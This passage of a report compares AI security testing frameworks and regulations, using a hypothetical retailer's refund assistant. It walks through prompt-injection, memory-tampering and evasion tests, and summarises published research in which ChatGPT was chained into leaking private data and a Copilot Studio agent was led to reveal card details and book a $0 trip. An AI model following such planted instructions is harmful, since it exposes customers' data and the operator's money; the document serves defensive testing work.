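| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Would the retailer notice a malicious plugin? |
| Untraceability | Can an investigator trace a refund to the text that caused it? |

Each category starts with a general requirement and breaks it down into narrower tests, usually seven. Each test lists what to assess and the steps to take, and some include sample prompts. Huang leaves threat modelling, risk ranking, ordinary application testing and detailed repairs to other publications. Some tests adapt established security practice, but Huang cautions that others are emerging methods that may need specialists or tools still under development.

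The steps generally explain what to try and what to watch for, but not what counts as a failure. Huang encourages teams to agree on their own measures, such as the share of attempts that succeed, the time taken to detect and contain an attack, and the number of malicious actions that nobody noticed. The retailer's team would have to add such measures to each test, as in the two examples below.

Some of Huang's tests check whether an agent can use a temporary permission for an unrelated task or keep it after the task is finished. For example, when an employee approves an £80 refund, the assistant might receive ten minutes' permission to make payments above £50. The testers then try to obtain a second large refund that no employee approved.

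The testers work on a copy of the system with a refund tool that records payments without making them. After an employee approves the first refund, the testers ask for £70 on a different order. They also make the same request in a session with no approval, to confirm that the tool normally rejects it. They measure how often the tool accepts the second refund and how long the permission lasts after the first refund is complete. They also check whether the log wrongly names the employee as the approver of both.

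If the assistant passes on the second request in 30 of 50 trials and the tool pays each time, the attack success rate is 60 per cent. But that figure only reflects how often the assistant passed on the request. The flaw is in the tool, which accepts an approval for any order, and the testers can confirm this by calling the tool directly. The retailer could fix it by tying each approval to one order and one amount, and cancelling the approval after use.

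The retailer's assistant would be exposed to **memory tampering** if it kept notes on each customer between conversations. The testers try to use a false statement in one session to get an unjustified refund in another. In the first session, a test customer claims that the retailer has waived the returns deadline for them. In the second, the same customer asks for a refund on an order that is past the deadline. A control group of test customers asks for the same refund without having made the claim.

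| Invented result | False claim | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Assistant stores the false claim | 60 | 0 |
| Assistant requests the refund in the second session | 15 | 3 |

In the control group, the assistant gets the deadline wrong 3 per cent of the time without any attack. The false claim raises this rate to 15 per cent, so the retailer should attribute about 12 percentage points to the tampering. The testers can then repeat the second session a week later to measure how long the false claim lasts. They can also repeat it after an employee has deleted the note, to check whether deletion works, and from another customer's account, to check whether the claim spreads to other people.

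Huang also includes attacks that exploit gaps in an agent's memory. An attacker can split a suspicious operation into harmless-looking steps and carry them out in separate sessions. If a customer spreads ten £45 refunds over ten conversations, an assistant with access only to the current conversation cannot connect them. The testers should check whether anything else in the system adds them up.

### Separate procedures for language models and classifiers

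The OWASP AI Exchange describes a general eight-step procedure. The team defines its objectives and scope, studies the system, identifies threats, develops attack scenarios, runs the tests, assesses the risks, plans and makes fixes, and retests. The Exchange then covers generative AI, such as the language model in the assistant, separately from predictive AI, such as the fraud classifier.

For prompt injection, the team collects known attacks, adapts them to the application and decides how to detect whether each one succeeded. If an attack is meant to trigger an action, checking for that action is more effective than scanning the model's answer, according to the Exchange. The retailer's test program should therefore search the refund log for payments on ineligible orders, since the assistant might refuse in the chat and still call the refund tool. The team also varies the attacks, for example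 with synonyms or different text encodings, to see whether filters still recognise them.

The system fails the test only if a successful injection causes harm that is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. The Exchange lets teams take alerts and response times into account. If payments took two days to clear and an alert let an employee cancel them within an hour, the retailer might accept some risk of a false refund. The same reasoning would not apply to a customer's address, because nobody can undo the disclosure once the assistant has revealed it. The Exchange also warns against dismissing a very harmful result because it rarely appeared in testing.

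For evasion attacks on a classifier, the testers first work out which inputs an attacker could realistically produce. A fraudster can choose the amount and hour of a refund request but can't make a new customer account five years old. The testers also limit how far an input may differ from a normal one, so that other checks wouldn't catch it. Within those limits, they can run white-box or black-box searches, develop attacks on a substitute model and try them on the real one, or use their knowledge of the subject to guess which changes might work.

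The team can leave out methods that the expected attacker could not use, and can usually stop once it finds a realistic input that causes unacceptable harm. In one of the Exchange's examples, a private model estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers first adjust inputs to the real model but find none that are both realistic and harmful. They then train a substitute model on an available collection of horse photographs with known ages. Several attacks developed on the substitute also work on the original, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

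The Exchange also has procedures for agents and RAG that are more specific than OWASP's 2025 checklists. Testers should first confirm that each control works in normal use, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the attack defeated it or it was already broken. They should query the document index directly with different users' accounts. If the index returns a passage the user isn't allowed to see, the test has failed, even if the model declines to quote it. They should also delete a document and check that no cached copy remains. Otherwise, after a retailer deletes a planted complaint, its system could still retrieve the complaint's instructions from the cache.

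### Isolation and agreed limits

The Exchange tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. This makes the results realistic, but a copy of the assistant could pay out real money or email real customers during the test. The retailer needs to copy the assistant's settings but replace everything the assistant can affect with harmless substitutes.

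The exercise can also endanger systems the retailer doesn't own. An agent may take actions its testers did not expect, and if the test environment can reach outside networks, the agent may treat another organisation's system as part of the exercise.

The three guides say little about how to prevent this, so a team could follow them and still leave its test agent connected to the internet. OWASP's rules of engagement include requirements for the test environment, emergency procedures and the ability to undo changes, but leave each organisation to decide what those requirements should be. Huang tells testers to set up protected environments during preparation, but that outline doesn't specify what the protection should be. The OWASP AI Exchange's eight-step procedure has no isolation step. It suggests a dedicated testing interface for indirect injection, but the purpose is to send the attack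 along the same route as real untrusted data.

The retailer's own rules should therefore be more concrete. The test environment should block outgoing connections by default and allow only those the test needs. It should use invented customers, a refund tool that cannot send money, and access keys that do not work on the live system. Before the exercise starts, someone should try to connect from the test environment to an outside server that the retailer controls. If the connection succeeds, the environment is not isolated. Huang recommends a similar check that an agent can reach only approved addresses, and the retailer should repeat the check whenever the configuration changes.

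Isolation cannot fully cover a rented model, because it runs on the supplier's machines. The retailer needs the supplier's permission for the tests, as well as a spending cap and a maximum request rate. It should also agree in advance what will halt the exercise, such as real customer data appearing in an answer, a real payment or traffic to an unexpected address. Any tester should be able to call a halt, and the person running the environment should then cut the network connection and cancel the keys. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, since the test may be about whether it follows instructions. Afterwards, the team has to remove its planted complaints, false memories and test accounts.

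The team should have a separate rule for when to stop. For evasion, the Exchange says to continue searching for as long as the expected attacker would be willing and able to. The length of the test therefore depends on which attacker the retailer expects. Few people would spend a week on one £50 refund, but a criminal group that could repeat the trick on thousands of orders might spend months.

The team also needs to repeat tests enough times to catch random behaviour. OWASP gives the example of flagging a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it succeeds after 15 attempts. If an attack has an independent 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. The team would need 149 attempts to raise that probability to 95 per cent.

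### Records and reports

The team should save enough detail for someone else to repeat each attack: the model version, system prompt, full conversation, retrieved passages, tool calls and result. OWASP suggests giving each conversation an identifier and tagging its turns, because some attacks succeed only after a long exchange. The OWASP AI Exchange asks for the steps to reproduce a finding in an agent and the rate at which testers reproduced it. The rate matters because an attack reported as successful could have worked every time or only once in 200 attempts.

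OWASP recommends recording each finding's test case, evidence, impact and proposed repair, and rating its severity on a four-level scale from low to critical. Testers should report serious findings without waiting for the final report. If they discover on the first day that the live refund tool accepts anyone's order number, they need to know whom to call and how quickly that person must respond.

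The report should also record what the retailer's defenders noticed. OWASP notes that attacks can each stay below every alert threshold but together form an unusual pattern. If the red team obtained a series of small refunds and nobody noticed until the debriefing, the retailer has a monitoring problem as well as a flaw in its refund rules.

Counting findings is a poor way to judge the exercise. A report with only three findings may mean that the assistant is well protected, that the testers were inexperienced or that they ran out of time. OWASP lists the number of vulnerabilities as one possible measure but considers testing the agreed scenarios more important. After the debriefing, the team corrects any mistakes in the report and passes the risks to the people responsible for them. Testers test again after the repairs. The OWASP AI Exchange also treats gaps in coverage as findings. If the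 supplier refused to allow resource-exhaustion tests, the report should list that refusal alongside the successful attacks.

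## What do the frameworks from Tenable and other companies test?

Companies that sell security products, cloud services or AI platforms also publish frameworks. Tenable, which sells exposure management, has a five-step framework that checks what surrounds an AI system and how people use it. The framework has no procedure for testing whether a model resists attack.

### Tenable's five steps

The framework comes from Tenable's *Security for AI*, a blog post for people who run security in large organisations. SC Media's *Total AI awareness* names the post's author as Robert Huber, Tenable's chief security officer. The framework dates from early May 2026 at the latest, since Security Arsenal (2026), a security company's blog, described a five-step Tenable framework on 4 May. The table applies each step to the retailer.

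| Step | What the retailer would check |
|---|---|
| 1. Set a policy on acceptable use | Do employees know which AI tools they may use, and whether they may paste a customer's complaint into one? |
| 2. Discover AI across the organisation | Does the inventory include the assistant, old test copies of it and tools that employees installed themselves? |
| 3. Secure workloads and agents | Can the assistant's account do more than its job requires? Can outsiders reach its servers or search index? |
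| 4. Assess how people use AI | What do employees type into AI tools, what data do they share, and does anyone attempt a jailbreak? |
| 5. Analyse AI risks alongside other exposures | Do weaknesses in different places add up to a route to the refund tool? |

The policy in step 1 lists approved and unapproved tools, acceptable uses, the data employees may share and the consequences of breaking the rules. The retailer can enforce it, for example, by blocking unapproved chatbots on company laptops. But the policy binds only employees, so it doesn't apply to a customer who plants an instruction in a complaint.

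Huber writes that other security chiefs name discovery as one of their biggest challenges. Tenable's *How much cyber risk does AI create for organizations?* (2026) describes a customer that found 12 copies of OpenClaw, an AI agent it had not approved, on its cloud systems. A quality assurance contractor with access to the customer's keys and much of its source code had installed the agents and controlled them through the messaging service Telegram. A red team assigned to attack the retailer's assistant could miss agents like these.

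The framework has no way to check how complete the discovery is. The retailer could install ten harmless AI tools across the company, such as a browser extension on one laptop and a model library on a cloud server, and count how many appear in the inventory. If only six do, it has probably missed other tools.

Step 3 is closest to the tests in earlier sections. The retailer looks for unsafe settings, known software flaws and accounts with more permissions than they need, and traces the routes from the assistant to important systems. Tenable also wants companies to be able to isolate a compromised agent quickly, and the retailer can time this in a drill. If cancelling the assistant's keys takes three hours, an attacker can keep collecting refunds for that long.

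In step 4, the security team watches prompts for sensitive data, jailbreak attempts and prompt injection. This is monitoring, not testing. The team can count only the injection attempts its software recognises, and it still has to find out whether any of them worked.

Step 5 changes the order of repairs by considering what an intruder could reach through each flaw, as well as how severe the flaw is. For example, the retailer might have a critical flaw on a server that holds only old advertisements, and a medium one on the laptop of an employee who can edit the assistant's document store. Under Tenable's approach, the team would repair the laptop first, because an intruder could use it to plant a forged returns policy, which the assistant may act on.

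### Why Tenable starts with the surroundings

Tenable argues that AI risk rarely comes from a single asset. In its main example, an employee uses an approved support chatbot that works through agents on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, and these agents have wide access to the company's business systems. An attacker exploits an unpatched flaw on the employee's laptop, takes control of an agent and steals the data. Because the attacker does not have to trick the model, even a model that refused every jailbreak would not have prevented the theft.

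Tenable backs the argument with its own claims about its customers. It says it detected 457 million AI-related security issues in 30 days at more than 7,000 organisations, an average of 62,000 per organisation, and attributes them mainly to misconfigurations and unmanaged software dependencies. The total is hard to interpret. It came from 274 detection plugins, so it would rise if Tenable wrote more of them, even if its customers were no less secure. One bad setting copied to a thousand machines may also count as a thousand issues. Each issue is a weakness that an attacker may never find or use.

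According to the same post, 37 per cent of findings are something other than a catalogued software flaw, but these account for 63 per cent of the points where breaches begin. If both figures are right, such a finding is nearly three times as likely as a catalogued flaw to be where a breach starts. The post does not explain how Tenable established where the breaches began, which is hard to learn from a product that looks for weaknesses.

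Figures on permissions are easier to accept because software can read the permissions directly from a company's settings. Voice&Data's *Tenable report warns of growing AI exposure gap in cloud environments* describes an analysis of anonymised data from 2025, in which Tenable found that 18 per cent of organisations had given AI services administrative permissions that they rarely audited, and 65 per cent had cloud credentials that nobody used or replaced. The retailer's refund tool could easily have either problem.

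A survey that Tenable commissioned and developed with the Cloud Security Alliance supports the argument less than Tenable suggests. According to Tenable's *How Rapid AI Adoption Is Creating an Exposure Gap* (2025), 34 per cent of organisations had suffered an AI-related breach. Tenable points out that two of the top three causes, exploited vulnerabilities (21 per cent) and insiders (18 per cent), are not unique to AI. But together they account for 39 per cent, so most respondents named another cause. The survey also found that only 26 per cent carried out AI-specific security tests, such as red teaming. Tenable presents this as a failing, but its five steps do not include such a test.

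### A clean result and a successful attack

A retailer could complete all five steps and still lose money to the planted complaint. It could have a sensible policy, an inventory that lists the assistant, a refund tool account that can only pay refunds, monitoring of employees' prompts, and no route in through a laptop or server. The attacker would submit the complaint through the public form, and the assistant would pay a refund using a permission it needs for its job.

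Step 5 might show that the public form leads to the document store and from there to the refund tool, but a tester has to send an instruction along that path and count the payments to learn whether it works. The framework would also miss an evasion attack on the fraud classifier and a membership inference attack on a fine-tuned model, because both attacks use the model's normal interface and need no misconfiguration.

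The two kinds of work complement each other. Checking permissions shows how much damage a successful injection could do, and discovering a second assistant with the same refund key would give the testers another system to attack.

### What Tenable's researchers found

Tenable's researchers also attack AI products, and their results show what the five steps leave out. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried to contain indirect prompt injection by using a second model, with no access to the user's stored memories, to browse the web. The researchers put instructions in the comments under a blog post they had created and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. The browsing model followed the instructions and included further instructions in its answer. ChatGPT later read that answer as part of its own conversation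 and followed the further instructions.

The researchers combined this with a way to bypass OpenAI's check on unsafe links, which let them send a user's private information to an outside server. In another demonstration, they planted a false memory so that the leak continued in later conversations. They also created a website that ChatGPT's search would find, and so reached users who had only asked a question.

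The main weakness was that one model's output became the other's input, which defeated the separation between them. Inspecting settings would not have revealed this, because the separation was in place. If the retailer used one model to summarise complaints and another to decide refunds, its testers should check whether an instruction in a complaint can pass through the summary to the second model.

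The researchers mostly tested GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. They showed that each attack was possible but did not report how often it succeeded. They told OpenAI about all seven and helped it fix some. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* also reported that some remained unfixed.

An experiment from December 2025 is much closer to the retailer's case. Tenable's researchers built a travel-booking agent in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product that lets employees create agents without writing code. According to SecurityBrief US, the agent could make and change bookings without human help, and the researchers loaded it with invented customer records, including card details. Its rules required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio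 Security Risk* (2025) reports that the researchers used a simple prompt injection to make the agent reveal card details and book a trip for $0.

Steps 2 and 3 might have reduced the damage here. Discovery could have found the agent, and a reviewer checking its permissions could have asked why it could set a price of zero or read card numbers. But only an attack could show that the identity rule failed. The rule was an instruction to the model, so a reviewer who read the configuration would have seen it and might have marked it as in place.

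Tenable's researchers also found three flaws in Gemini that Google has since fixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*, they then advised security teams to assume that attackers' content will reach their AI systems indirectly, use several layers of defence, and regularly carry out penetration tests for prompt injection. Tenable's framework doesn't include such a test, so a retailer that follows the framework should add this test as a sixth step, using OWASP's procedure.

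### The AI Exposure product

Tenable One AI Exposure carries out much of the framework. It became generally available in January 2026 as part of Tenable One, the company's main platform. According to Help Net Security's *Tenable One AI Exposure delivers unified visibility and governance*, the product finds approved and unapproved AI, connects what it finds with data on accounts and infrastructure, and helps correct settings and enforce policies.

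The product's coverage has grown. Tenable's *Close your AI exposure gap with unified exposure management* names ChatGPT Enterprise and several Microsoft Copilot products as supported. A later announcement, in Help Net Security's *Tenable broadens AI visibility across major LLMs and AI tools*, lists Anthropic's Claude and adds Google Gemini, MCP deployments and AI programming tools. These are mostly products that employees use. Discovery might find the retailer's assistant on a cloud server, but the retailer should ask whether Tenable's product can also read customers' conversations with an application the retailer built.

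Tenable says the product detects and stops prompt injection and jailbreak attempts, but its page gives no detection rate. A buyer should ask for that and the false alarm rate. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 messages the retailer receives in a month are attacks. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate messages would raise about 109 alerts, only nine of them real. If it blocked every flagged message, it would stop about 100 legitimate customer messages a month.

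The same page describes Tenable as a contributor to OWASP's guidance on large language models and generative AI, but does not name the documents or the contributions. Many kinds of companies contribute to OWASP's projects, so Tenable's contributions do not make the five steps an OWASP method.

### Reviewing agents that other people built

In August 2026 Tenable launched the CyberAgents Exchange, a public registry of AI components for security work. It lists agents, MCP servers, playbooks that combine several agents, and skills (reusable instructions that give an agent a new ability). According to CyberAgents Exchange's *The open exchange for cybersecurity AI agents*, anyone can submit a listing, and the code stays in the contributor's own repository. The exchange tells users to vet agents themselves before relying on them.

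Tenable (2026) announced an additional review, the AI Inspector, with OpenAI on 3 September. The review doesn't cover the retailer's refund assistant, but the security team might want a skill from the registry to sort fraud alerts. Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes the process in some detail.

Reviewers first specify the exact version of the code they will examine, and any material change requires a new review. They rate how much they trust the owner and authors, looking for warning signs such as throwaway accounts. Tenable's software then scans for personal data, prompt injection and jailbreak risks, and the contributor must resolve anything it flags. An OpenAI model examines what remains, and human experts review the component. Reviewers also install the component in an isolated environment, using only the documented steps, and compare its behaviour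 with its documentation.

The model used depends on the kind of submission. OpenAI offers approved security teams the model versions Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attack research.

| Submission | What reviewers look for | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions without code | Hidden instructions, or permission for an agent to do more than it should | Standard model |
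| Code that mainly reads data | Unsafe dependencies, badly stored keys, undisclosed connections | Daybreak Blue |
| Code useful for both defence and attack | Scanning, password guessing or changes to security tools | Daybreak Blue, with Red if Blue refuses |
| Attack tools | Whether the registry should accept them at all, then whether they are what they claim to be | Daybreak Red |

A skill without code moves to the third class if it tells an agent to scan systems, because the agent will do the scanning. If a model refuses to analyse a component, reviewers record the refusal, reconsider the classification and use a less restricted model, rather than counting the refusal as a pass. This rule makes sense for any test that uses a model as a judge, since a refusal can look like an absence of findings.

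The first scan can catch things a person would overlook. In Tenable's example, a line in a skill file looks blank to a person, but its invisible characters give a model a harmless test instruction and a request not to mention it.

The reviewing model is itself vulnerable to prompt injection because the text it reads may contain instructions. Tenable addresses this by clearly marking the submission as data. That should reduce the risk but cannot remove it, so the separate scan for hidden text and the human review are still necessary.

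Hard security failures block approval, but Tenable can accept lesser findings if it records a reason and a follow-up plan. Tenable does not define a hard failure or set a limit on how often an attack may succeed. The isolated run mostly tests whether a component does what its author says, and a component that does can still follow an instruction planted in an email it reads.

Tenable's two accounts also differ on which components get this review. In September it said the Inspector was for selected high-risk submissions. By October, according to IT Business Net's *Tenable Uses OpenAI GPT Cyber Models to Advance Agentic Security Review* (2026), it was choosing components that had "demonstrated measurable results". A risky component with no record of success may therefore never get the deeper review, so users can't tell from a missing approval whether a component is safe.

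Users also need to check that they are installing the version Tenable reviewed. They get the code directly from its author, so the retailer could read that Tenable had approved a skill and then download a version released the following week. It should treat every update as unreviewed.

IT Business Net lists three approved skills. Tenable's own security team wrote one of them, so Tenable reviewed its own contribution, though this doesn't show that its reviews were lax. The team reports that the skill cut the time for threat hunting (searching a network for intruders) by 75 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure the skill's security. The other two skills work with data from Tenable's products.

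### Google, Databricks and Cisco

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 to extend established security practice to AI. It began as six broad principles, such as including AI in threat detection and judging an AI system's risks within the business process around it. Google later added the map of components and risks that OWASP's AI Testing Guide uses. The map also lists recommended controls and separates the duties of a model's maker from those of the company using it, which would help the retailer decide what to demand from its supplier. The controls include red teaming, but SAIF does not provide test cases for it.

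The Databricks AI Security Framework is mainly a catalogue of controls. Its second version, from 2025, divides an AI system into 12 components and lists 62 risks and 64 controls. It also gives advice on applying the controls on the platform Databricks sells to companies for storing data and building AI systems. The retailer could look up its document store, read about poisoned data and find controls such as restricting who can edit documents. The framework wouldn't show whether a forged policy page could still get past those controls.

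Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, published its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in December 2025. The framework is a taxonomy that, like MITRE's ATLAS, starts from attackers' objectives and breaks them down into techniques and more specific methods. It also covers harmful content, so the retailer could use it to classify both a planted refund and a jailbroken answer about a power tool. It gives testers common labels but no test procedures.

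### A seller's interest and a seller's data

Tenable's framework describes a problem that Tenable's product solves. Tenable says a company's existing tools are a good starting point for discovery, but that complete discovery needs specialised ones. The condensed version, *The 5-step framework for closing the AI exposure gap*, leads directly to that product, Tenable One. A company that sold red-team exercises might well have put testing at step 2. Databricks also has an interest in recommending controls that its customers can apply on its platform.

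A vendor's business relationships may also affect which flaws it reports. Tenable joined an OpenAI partner programme in June, and OpenAI's models now help to run the AI Inspector (Tenable, 2026). Tenable already had a connection with OpenAI through ChatGPT Enterprise when it published the flaws in ChatGPT, seven months before joining the programme, so that connection did not prevent criticism. But readers cannot know what a partner decides not to investigate or publish, so the retailer should not rely on one vendor for news about flaws in another's product.

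Vendors have data that OWASP's volunteers could hardly collect. Tenable can look inside thousands of companies' systems and count the accounts with excessive permissions, including at companies that have never reported an incident. Such data could help fill the gaps in OWASP's incident record, but it covers only the vendors' customers, who may differ from companies that don't buy security products.

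The retailer can trust these sources most on claims it can check. If Tenable says that AI services often have administrative permissions, an employee can look up the refund tool's permissions in an afternoon, with or without Tenable's product. A claim that a product stops prompt injection or reduces risk by some percentage is harder to check. Before paying for the product, the retailer could run the planted complaint 200 times with it on and 200 times with it off, and compare the number of refunds.

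## What do governments and standards bodies ask to be tested?

Governments, unlike vendors, can make testing compulsory, but they have seldom done so for AI security. Under most official documents, a company should test its system but can decide for itself which attacks to try and what result is good enough.

The documents also differ in legal weight. A law binds everyone it covers. A standard is agreed in a recognised body, and companies follow it by choice or because a contract requires it. Guidance is advice. The European Union (EU) also has harmonised standards, each of which supports a particular law. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

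### NIST's guidance in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary set of outcomes for organisations to reach, grouped under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. In one of them, Measure 2.7, the organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. In others, it documents its test sets, metrics and tools, tests in conditions similar to live use, and involves assessors who did not build the system. The retailer could meet these outcomes by having an outside team test a faithful copy of the assistant, but the framework does not specify which tests the team should run.

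A 2024 companion document for generative AI goes a little further, suggesting red teaming to assess resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. Like OWASP's risk lists, it names attacks without giving a test procedure.

NIST is also adapting its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published on 16 December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attacks by people who use AI. The retailer's assistant belongs in the first area, for which Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* mentions customer service as an example. The draft follows the general framework's outcomes, one of which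 is that an organisation uses security tests and exercises to find improvements. This outcome gives organisations a reason to test but doesn't set out a procedure. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

A third project could eventually be more concrete. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use to protect their systems. It already includes penetration testing and testing by developers. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for a particular use, so an overlay for agents could explain what a penetration test of a refund tool should include. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned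 uses:

- adapting and using a generative assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By December 2026 its project page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released for discussion in January. The outline could help the retailer with its fraud classifier but not with its assistant. NIST explains that even when the overlays are finished, organisations will be free to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

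Readers may find these projects under two names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so NIST renamed the overlays, previously called COSAiS, and the Cyber AI Profile, now the Cyber SI Profile. Older documents keep their old titles.

### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies. It is not a law, but national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to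 adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

In each provision, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim that it follows the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Testing provision | Force |
|---|---|
| Developers test every model, application and system they release, as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| Operators test a system before deploying it, with the developers' support | Shall |
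| Developers and operators re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Shall |
| Both use independent security testers with skills relevant to the system | Should |
| Developers share their findings with operators | Should |
| Developers check that a model's outputs do not reveal private details of the model or its training data | Should |
| Developers check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system | Should |
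| Developers test again after a major update, as if the model were new | Should |

The retailer is an operator because it deploys the assistant. It probably also counts as a developer, since ETSI's definition includes anyone who adapts a model or system. It therefore can't leave the testing to its supplier. The standard requires the retailer to re-run evaluations on the rented model but only recommends that the supplier share its findings. If the supplier doesn't share them, the retailer has to devise its own evaluations and can't compare its results with the supplier's.

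The provision on unintended influence comes closest to covering the planted complaint. A customer who can trigger refunds by writing a complaint clearly has such influence, but checking for it is only a recommendation. The testing requirements do not specify any attacks, so typing a few known injection phrases into the chat might be enough to meet them.

ETSI leaves the method for evaluating systems against the standard to a separate document, TS 104 216. In January 2026, techUK reported that ETSI was still developing it. Without it, assessors have only the general wording of the provisions.

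### What the EU AI Act makes compulsory

The EU AI Act is a law that can apply to a British retailer serving customers in the EU. Two of its articles directly concern security testing.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Article 15 does not prescribe a test, but Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Providers choose these thresholds themselves but must set them in advance.

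Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, to find and reduce society-wide risks such as help with making weapons. A provider could do all this well without learning anything about the refund tool. It must describe its adversarial testing in the documentation it keeps for the authorities, but not in the documentation it gives to retailers.

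The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. High-risk systems have more time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved their dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains:

| Systems | Articles 9 and 15 apply from |
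|---|---|
| Those in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers cited the lack of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay, but they chose fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished. A system that reaches the market before the duties take effect for it is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, so a company might rush out a weakly tested system in November 2027.

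The retailer's assistant is not in any of the listed areas. Nor is its fraud classifier, because the entry on credit checks excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If the retailer started using AI to decide which customers may buy on credit, Articles 9 and 15 would probably apply to that system. Otherwise, the Act requires the retailer to tell customers they are talking to an AI system, but not to test whether it resists attack.

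Data protection law comes closer to requiring a test. Both the EU and British versions call for organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. The retailer holds customers' addresses and orders, so this applies to the assistant. The provision doesn't mention AI or specify which tests to run.

### The draft European cybersecurity standard

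Article 15 will depend heavily on a harmonised standard that is not yet final. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrical standards, sent a draft to their members for comment in May 2026. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments on it until 15 July.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* repeats the Act's list of attacks and is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works. It has separate headings for tests of poisoning, adversarial input, confidentiality and model exploitation, and for red teaming. For adversarial input, the headings cover which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the test, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, without which an attack success rate is hard to interpret.

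The testing chapter ends with acceptance criteria, which could fill the biggest gap in the Act. But the chapter is only about three pages long, and the acceptance criteria share a page with two other kinds of test and the start of the next chapter. That leaves little room for a numerical limit for each kind of attack, so providers will probably still have to set their own.

The draft also allows a provider to use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable for a particular system, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft includes this exception because AI security techniques are still developing and are not equally mature for every kind of system. That is true, but assessors will have to judge whether the justification is good enough, and they may disagree.

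Europe's standards bodies are under pressure to finish the AI Act standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote on a standard if members approve the draft at the comment stage. They then hold reviewers' comments for the next version. This saves time, but the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

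The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. The standard will create a presumption of compliance only once the Commission also cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first AI Act standard to get this far was EN 18286, on quality management. Following EN 18286 gives a company a presumption that its management processes comply, but not that its system resists attack. Following ETSI's standard didn't give a company that second presumption either, because the Commission had not cited it.

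### ISO/IEC 27090 and OWASP's influence

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security threats, on 14 October 2026, after work that began in 2022. ISO/IEC (2026) say it is meant to inform organisations about the consequences of threats specific to AI, and about how to detect and mitigate them. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

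ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent summary of the standard, lists at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. The standard has about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and reduce it. One annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect. The retailer could use it to see which attacks to consider before fine-tuning a model. None of the main chapters is about testing, and the advice on detection is about noticing an attack, not finding out whether one would succeed.

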